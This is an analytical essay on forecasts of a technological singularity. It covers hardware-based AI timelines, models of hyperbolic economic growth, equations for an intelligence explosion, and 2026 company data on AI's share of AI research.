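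Nobody has scored what an ordinary engineer would have predicted in 1999, so these percentages have no baseline. Some of the predictions were also easy. In his list for 2009, Kurzweil wrongly predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but his prediction that local roads would still be conventional counted as a separate success. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, than on hardware and biology, which is odd given that his method starts from hardware.

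### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

The two best-known dates, both from Kurzweil, are still in the future. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity.

As of October 2026, no AI system could do everything a human can do, which includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming. But a forecast of human-level machines by 2029 no longer looks far-fetched. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every task. A year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

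The hardware argument for 2045 is much weaker. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing as all human brains combined by 2049. Reaching that level from 2023 takes 41 more doublings, which at one every two years would take until about 2105. The date for a single human-level machine depends much less on cheap hardware, because companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one model. Moravec thought nobody would dedicate such an expensive computer to imitating one person, but he did foresee that large computers would do the learning and that people would then copy the results into many smaller machines.

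### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single date with a probability distribution. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computing needed to train a human-level mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing needed to run one.

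Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, of the computing required. The lowest is the computing that a brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). The highest is all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. One of the others starts from the size of the human genome, and three scale up from existing neural networks. The lowest and highest anchors are 56 doublings apart, which is more than a century at one doubling every two years. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets.

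The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 she moved the even chance to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She now thought that AI capable of automating AI research would be enough to be transformative, and that developers might be able to train it on fairly short tasks. In a published debate in late 2023, she gave a median of about 2036 for a slightly different event, AI becoming able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

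None of her main reasons for the revision concerned the brain. The anchors gave her a very wide range, and she placed the date within it by judging what kind of AI was needed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that machines and brains use computing so differently that equal amounts of it needn't produce equal abilities.

Developers have since tested the lowest anchor. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and by 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. None of the resulting models was transformative in Cotra's sense. She had given that anchor a weight of only 5%, so this doesn't refute her forecast.

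### Whether computing brings the software with it

All of these dates assume that once there is enough computing power, the algorithms and the data will follow. Moravec argued for this assumption from experience. Robots running at one million instructions a second could follow a white line, and at 100 million they could follow a road. Programs that read printed text had relied on hand-made rules, but they began to learn from examples once computers were fast enough. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

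Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In an interview in Edge's *The Singularity*, he granted that the software was more controversial. He expected it to come from copying the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells that would scan the brain from inside.

Developments since 2020 support Moravec more than McCarthy or Kurzweil. That year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly as model size, the amount of text and computing increased together. GPT-3, which OpenAI built on that finding, could translate and answer questions without specific training in those tasks. Developers have since greatly improved language models using much the same basic design, without relying on brain scans.

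But progress depended on more than computing power. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as an earlier model four times its size, but on more text, and Chinchilla did better. The way developers used the computing therefore mattered as well as the amount. Computing didn't supply the text either, which came from the Internet, where people had written it for other reasons. A large model is trained on trillions of words, while a person probably hears and reads fewer than a billion by adulthood, so a machine with the brain's computing power doesn't automatically learn as efficiently as a brain.

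Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The gains have been largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Progress has been slower in housework, where there is no comparable store of examples and each attempt takes time in the real world. Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on robot vision, yet models running on a graphics card that matches his estimate are much better at writing programs than at tidying a kitchen.

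## Economic history as evidence for accelerating growth

Another argument for a coming acceleration is based on the size of the world economy rather than computing power. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If the growth rate rises with output, the curve reaches infinity on a finite date, as the 1960 population projection did. Output can't become infinite, so the pattern must break at some point. The dispute is over whether it has already broken or whether growth will first become far faster than any on record.

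### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his students only suggested why a larger population might grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave an economic reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use an idea at once, so inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. His simplest model has three assumptions:

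1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α (alpha) is below 1 because land is fixed, so extra workers each add less.
2. As Malthus argued, population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. It therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person.

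Together these give:

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

This is the hyperbola again, since the growth rate is proportional to the number of people.

Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population. The line gives growth of 1.6% a year for the three billion people of 1960, while the actual rate over the next decade was 2.0%. For today's 8.2 billion it gives 4.3%, about five times the actual rate.

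He had an explanation for why the pattern would end. Population can only grow so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. Above some income, people have fewer children and population growth falls. Technology could keep accelerating for a while. But if each advance makes the next one harder, as the economist Charles Jones proposed, technology eventually settles at a steady growth rate that depends on population growth.

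### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's more unusual test compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have developed faster. The table shows where the regions stood around 1500 and the densities Kremer's model predicts when calibrated to the Old World.

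| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

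This comparison of regions is probably the best evidence for the mechanism, because it doesn't require knowing how fast the ancient world grew. But there are only five cases, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking. The model also predicts the ranking better than the actual densities. It puts the density of the Americas at about a sixth of the real figure, and it needs research productivity about six times higher than Kremer's own regressions suggest. The ranking also doesn't show that growth was hyperbolic, since any model in which larger populations innovate faster would predict the same ranking.

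### An explosion in 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His preferred series runs from 10,000 BCE, when four million people each produced about $400 a year in 1990 prices, to 2019. The model is roughly:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

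Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ (delta) mostly reflects how fast what they have built wears out. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity. The shocks affect later growth, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its recovery.

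Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median path from 2019 reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this figure is meaningful only if the equation is right. Changing the starting year and the spacing of recent observations moves the median date to between 2041 and 2060. Fitting the model to the economist Brad De Long's output series, which ends in 2000, gives a date of 2022.

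Roodman also checked where the equation fails. For each date he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many possible continuations and found where the real value fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two observations were also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. So growth jumped more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and since then it has been slower and steadier.

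Actual growth is already well below the model's prediction. Without shocks or depreciation, the model's growth rate is 1/(B × years left before the explosion). If the explosion comes in 2047, growth should have been 6.5% a year in 2019, but it averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. The same curve requires output in 2025 to be about 55% higher than in 2019. The actual increase was about a fifth, according to International Monetary Fund figures, and the pandemic accounts for only a few percentage points of the difference.

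Roodman reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output, and he shows that standard growth theory is also unstable without its simplifying assumptions. In the usual textbook model, growth is steady because technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Growth accelerates if people instead reinvest output in everything, including technology and population. If workers, machines and skills double in a generation and technology doubles too, output quadruples. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so in the next generation every input triples and output rises ninefold. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, output in the same model took off and then collapsed.

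### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted a different curve to similar data, De Long's world product series, which goes back a million years. He modeled history as a sequence of eras of exponential growth, corresponding roughly to hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate is steady within each era and jumps between eras. He then used the size of past jumps to estimate the next one.

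Because income per person changed little before 1800, Kremer's population figures can stand in for output in a rough version of the calculation. Population doubled about every 158,000 years between 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, and about every 1,700 years between 10,000 BCE and 1500. World output now doubles in about 19 years. Growth in each era was therefore about 90 times faster than in the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about 11 weeks. Hanson's estimate was shorter, at days or weeks, and he thought a change on that scale was likely within a century.

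Two jumps between eras are very little to extrapolate from. The eras also don't rule out a singularity. Roodman points out in a reply to one of his critics that the era after next could begin within days of the next one, with the economy doubling in seconds.

### How much is known about the ancient world

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that most of the ancient data are too unreliable to show any pattern. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The archaeological series he considered more reliable were, if anything, slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. He agreed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

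The early acceleration in Kremer's data depends heavily on one number, the population in the year 1. With his figure of 170 million, population doubled about every 1,850 years before that date and about every 1,130 years from then to 1500. With 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed down. Kremer's appendix also includes an estimate of 300 million for the year 1.

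In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and he argued that three exponentials fit those centuries very poorly. A model with three eras also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He thought people find the eras plausible mainly because of a traditional story about revolutions, which he considered no more reliable than the population figures.

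Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when any positive B leads to a singularity. He also complained that almost nobody in this debate states how random errors behave, and that "fits well" has no clear meaning without this. But he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that the episodes are all behind us. The blog Cold Takes draws on the accelerating pattern in its argument about the coming century. Its post *A note on historical economic growth* calls past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with that pattern.

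Christiano is right that the evidence after 1500 favours acceleration over a constant rate. It is weaker evidence against Garfinkel's position, because a transition that took two or three centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it lasted. Yakovenko's population curve, which becomes hyperbolic only around 1700, falls between the two positions.

### When wealth stopped producing people

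Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about science, accepted that economic growth had been hyperbolic and asked why that pattern ended. In *1960* (2019), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he plotted the time the world economy took to double. This doubling time shrank until about 1960, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, and then stopped shrinking.

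Alexander's explanation follows Kremer's loop. For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. In rich countries, people came to spend extra wealth on machines rather than on having more children, and as Alexander put it, "tractors can't invent things". New ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer produced more inventors. AI could restore that link, because money could then buy researchers in the form of computing power. He expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually, and labelled the argument very speculative.

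Alexander overstated how steady the old trend was. He thought an ancient Egyptian with modern methods would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. But Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 gives a date of 3130, and Roodman's model, started from the output of 10,000 BCE, has a median explosion date of 1527. The link also didn't break completely. Societies kept adding researchers by sending more people to university, as the 18-fold rise in chip research shows. This can't continue forever, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%.

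In Roodman's illustrative growth model, whether growth explodes depends heavily on whether population responds to output. When output feeds back into population, machinery, skills and technology, growth explodes unless each doubling of technology cuts the new technology that a given research budget produces by a factor of at least 512. Roodman estimated a factor of about 8 from the data of Bloom and colleagues, so ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. If population no longer responds to output, the threshold falls to about 3, well below 8, and growth settles at a steady rate. Machines that could do everything workers do would raise the threshold back to about 512. The exact figures depend on the shares of output Roodman assigned to labour, machinery, skills and land.

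### Nordhaus's search for warning signs

If computers were already taking over this role, economic statistics should show it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, the answer depends on how easily information and computing can replace other inputs. If substitution is easy, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper. Capital then takes a growing share of income, and the whole economy starts to improve as fast as computers do. If substitution is hard, computing becomes a small part of costs, and the inputs that remain scarce limit growth.

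Nordhaus tested this in several ways, including whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether capital's share of income was rising and whether information equipment made up more of the capital stock. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that at that rate it would take about a century to reach the threshold.

Recent data would probably not change the result on productivity, since American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about as fast as in the late 1990s. But extending a slow trend for a century is weak evidence against acceleration, because hyperbolic growth is also slow for most of its course. The tests can show that an explosion hasn't started more reliably than they can predict when one would.

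### What the series can settle

The long record rules out one constant growth rate since the Stone Age, and nobody in this dispute defends one. It can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from one or two jumps, because that depends on growth before 1500, where the errors in the estimates are larger than the differences between the theories. Better statistics for recent decades wouldn't help much, because Garfinkel's completed transition and Alexander's broken loop would both produce the steady growth seen since 1960. Roodman's model also allows it as a run of bad luck, though an increasingly unlikely one.

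These readings differ on what happens if machines can do research, and the series contains no example of that. In the past 12,000 years, people could never turn output into new inventors faster than they could raise children. The record therefore supports a conditional claim, that growth tends to accelerate when output produces more inventors, much better than it supports a date for a singularity.

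Roodman's date can be tested soon. World output is growing about 3% a year, and for it to explode in 2047, his curve without shocks requires growth of about 10% a year by 2029 and 30% by about 2040. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* cites growth of 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, as a mark of transformative AI.

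## The intelligence explosion argument as a growth equation

Economic growth sped up as long as more output meant more inventors. The intelligence explosion argument holds that machines able to do research would restore that link and make it work much faster than before, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. The argument starts from this mechanism rather than a measured trend, since no historical data series includes machines that improve machines on their own. Whether the mechanism leads to an explosion depends mostly on the ratio of two numbers that economists have only begun to estimate.

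### Good's paragraph

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument famous in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most accounts date it to 1965). He began by claiming that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

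Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first machine scores 1 and the second 1.5, the next two score 1.75 and 1.875, and no machine reaches 2. Good gave no reason to rule this out, because he didn't discuss how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. Yudkowsky later restated the argument in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated those returns as an open problem.

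### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machines that learn by induction, turned the idea into a calculation. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial computer scientists. In the first equation, the community grows each year by the computing power that R buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose 0.173 so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years and one of size 2 halves it every two years.

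Together the equations produce hyperbolic growth, and c reaches infinity in a finite time whenever R is above zero. If R is 1, people spend enough each year to buy an artificial community as large as the human one at the starting price, and c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. If R is 0.1 it takes 11.1 years, and if R is 0.01 it takes 21.5. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Most of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and then about one more year to grow tenfold again.

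Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years. Ten thousand such machines, which he took to match the whole community, would then cost $100 million in about 2025. If spending from that point is $10 million a year, R is 0.1 and the equation reaches infinity in about 2036. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, hardware became cheaper sooner than Solomonoff projected. His figures imply $10,000 per machine in 2025, and a $2,000 graphics card passed Moravec's estimate that January. But his forecast also required a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could be 1 to 50 years away.

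He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He also admitted that for computing technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

A bigger problem is the second equation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of improvement in computing. By that rule, the 18-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014 should have led transistor counts to double every six weeks, but they still doubled every two years.

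### Vinge's two claims

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its usual name, the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The trigger would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

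Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, as Moravec did. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people believed, in which case computers could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge expected the trigger to set off a runaway lasting perhaps months or days, a prediction he based on Good's mechanism and not on any hardware trend.

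These two claims can fail separately. If no machine has passed human intelligence by the end of 2030, Vinge's date will be wrong, but the claim about a runaway will remain untested. He also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. Clock speeds did level off around 2004, but the cause was heat, and computing power per dollar kept improving.

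### Who does the research

To compare the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software it stands for algorithmic efficiency, so when A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. R is now research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as many results, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives:

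growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles.

When people do the research, R grows at some rate n that doesn't depend much on A. Growth then settles at the rate where the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder ideas:

long-run growth rate = (λ/β) × n

In chipmaking, for example, research effort grew about 6.7% a year from 1971 to 2014 and transistor counts grew 35% a year, so λ/β was about 5.

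When AI does the research, R can rise with A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to:

A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as the technology improves, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. If the ratio equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

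Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before (12 months, 10.4, 9.1). The doubling times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.8706), so the curve reaches infinity after about 93 months. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before (12 months, 13.8, 15.8), and the curve never reaches infinity.

| Improvement in A | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
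|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32-fold | 6.7 years | 5 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 million-fold | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |

The cases would be hard to tell apart in the first two years, when A would grow 4.5-fold with λ at 1.2 and 3.7-fold with λ at 0.8. An explosion can also be slow. With λ at 1.05, A takes 29 years to reach infinity. Even with λ at 0.8, where the loop fizzles, software improves a thousandfold in 20 years without any more people or computers.

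### Estimates for software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, collects estimates of this ratio. It calls the ratio r and defines it as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Most of its figures come from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, Epoch counted the different people who had written papers involving both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

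| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they differ by a factor of five, and the range for the estimate most relevant to AI includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The highest estimate is also the roughest. Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the 7% a year at which American programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown, and they advise particular caution with the result.

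They then raised the estimate for AI because efficiency figures leave out techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning, and gains in what a model can do at all. Each of these might double r. Their best guess was 1 to 4 if computing power keeps growing, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 if it stays fixed.

That range includes very different outcomes. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and they set λ to 1 in their worked examples. If r is 0.5, software then improves 13-fold in the first year, with each doubling taking longer than the last. If r is 2, it reaches infinity after 3.4 months. Real software would hit physical limits first, so Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds the distance to those limits as another unknown, along with the size of the initial speed-up.

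### Whether computing power caps the loop

The cut from 1–4 to 0.5–2 was a judgement, and much of the dispute is about how large the cut should be. AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, which need computers. If software doubles the number of AI researchers but the number of computers stays the same, each researcher gets half as much computing.

A simple way to model this is to split research effort into two inputs:

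R = (researchers)^a × (experiments)^(1−a)

If the number of experiments is fixed, the feedback loop works only through researchers, and the condition for an explosion becomes a × λ/β > 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that a cost-minimising company will spend a share of its research budget equal to a on researchers. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, λ/β would have to exceed 3 for an explosion.

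But better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers. In Eth and Davidson's example, if a new method allows people to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run an experiment of that size. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to A, the penalty disappears. The argument then depends on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who found that the efficiency of pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. That suggests some improvements only work, or only show up, on large models. With a fixed stock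 of computers, researchers would run out of such improvements.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure directly how well researchers can replace experiments. They found that the two replace each other easily under one version of their model and not at all under another. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive.

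Training time is a separate limit because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If the first run takes two months and each run takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. With a factor of 0.75, any number fits into eight months. Enough of each gain must be left over to keep the models improving, so an explosion requires a higher value of r.

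### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the singularity hypothesis requires implausible growth. Its defenders claim that continually accelerating growth will make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such a strong claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives four reasons to doubt it. Ideas become harder to find, for example in the chip industry. A single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. Finally, intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the inputs to it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in performance.

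Thorstad also examines a 2010 argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumed that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that sceptics doubt exactly this assumption and that little evidence supports it.

A fizzle requires β to be larger than λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas shows only that β is positive. Ideas for chips became much harder to find, yet λ/β for chips was about 5. Eth and Davidson also found high ratios for hardware, about 7 historically and 5 for graphics chips, though they think these are somewhat too high because factories also improved through practice and scale.

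The loop also doesn't need intelligence to rise in proportion to computing. Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when an improvement raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. A program that is no cleverer but needs half as much computing to run therefore counts as a doubling. A thousand times as many AI researchers of constant ability might produce rapid progress, although they would probably duplicate a lot of work, which lowers λ.

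Thorstad has a stronger case about bottlenecks, because the evidence on experiments is so mixed, and about duration, because estimates of r come from a period when software was far from any limit. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but argue that the limit is probably far above the first AI systems able to automate research, since the largest training runs already use about a hundred times as much computing as a human brain does while growing up. That is a reason to expect room for improvement in efficiency, but it doesn't show how long r would stay above 1 as researchers used up that room.

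### What the AI companies measure

Until recently nobody could check any of this against AI systems that do research. In 2026 AI companies began to publish measures of how much of their own work AI does. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compares Claude with Anthropic's researchers on research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

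Lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI may write longer code and because much of research is deciding what to try. The comparison of decisions is closer to what the growth equation requires, but Anthropic designed and ran it, and it does not measure how much faster the company's models improved as a result.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February to about $600 in late August, which is $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents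 useful, but it measures an input to research, and OpenAI sets the prices used to calculate it.

Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, and there is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took about a fifth longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

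### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used these reports to estimate whether the loop could sustain itself. The simple version of the equation assumes that research effort doubles whenever software doubles. They replaced this assumption with two steps, from software to the capability of models and from capability to research effort, so the condition has three factors:

(λ/β) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

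They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They used 1 for the first factor because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. They used 6.5 for the third because making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

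Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive between the two releases, each point raised productivity by 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. On this estimate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raised research effort about 1.5-fold, but a self-sustaining loop requires research effort to double. METR's survey of technical workers found productivity gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would mean 2 to 4% per point.

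The 9% estimate falls short of the threshold by less than the uncertainty in the inputs. The threefold figure for software covers only pretraining, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements. With that figure, the first factor rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the 9% comes from a self-report that is probably inflated, and research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, which would lower the first factor.

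A second method they describe also suggests that the loop hasn't reached that stage yet. Older estimates imply that gaining one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the same model. If so, running AI models would have to account for at least half of research spending before a one-point gain could raise research effort by 15%. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it was still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

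A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If a doubling of software raises research effort 1.5-fold and λ/β is 1, the feedback would eventually make software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in people and computers alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. The number can pass 1 before anyone can see an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, so rapid improvement in AI models is not evidence that an explosion has begun.

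### Starting, stalling and spreading

Good treated the first machine able to design better machines as enough for an intelligence explosion. Forecasters now ask separately whether such a machine will be built and whether progress will accelerate. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median estimated chance that progress in effective computing would triple in speed by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. The gap between these forecasts doesn't show that either is wrong, because they concern different events and the METR study is older.

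A loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI model whose training has two necessary steps, each using half of the computing. If AI research nearly eliminates the computing needed for the first step but doesn't improve the second, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer but slowly elsewhere, and Nordhaus's economic tests would then show nothing unusual.

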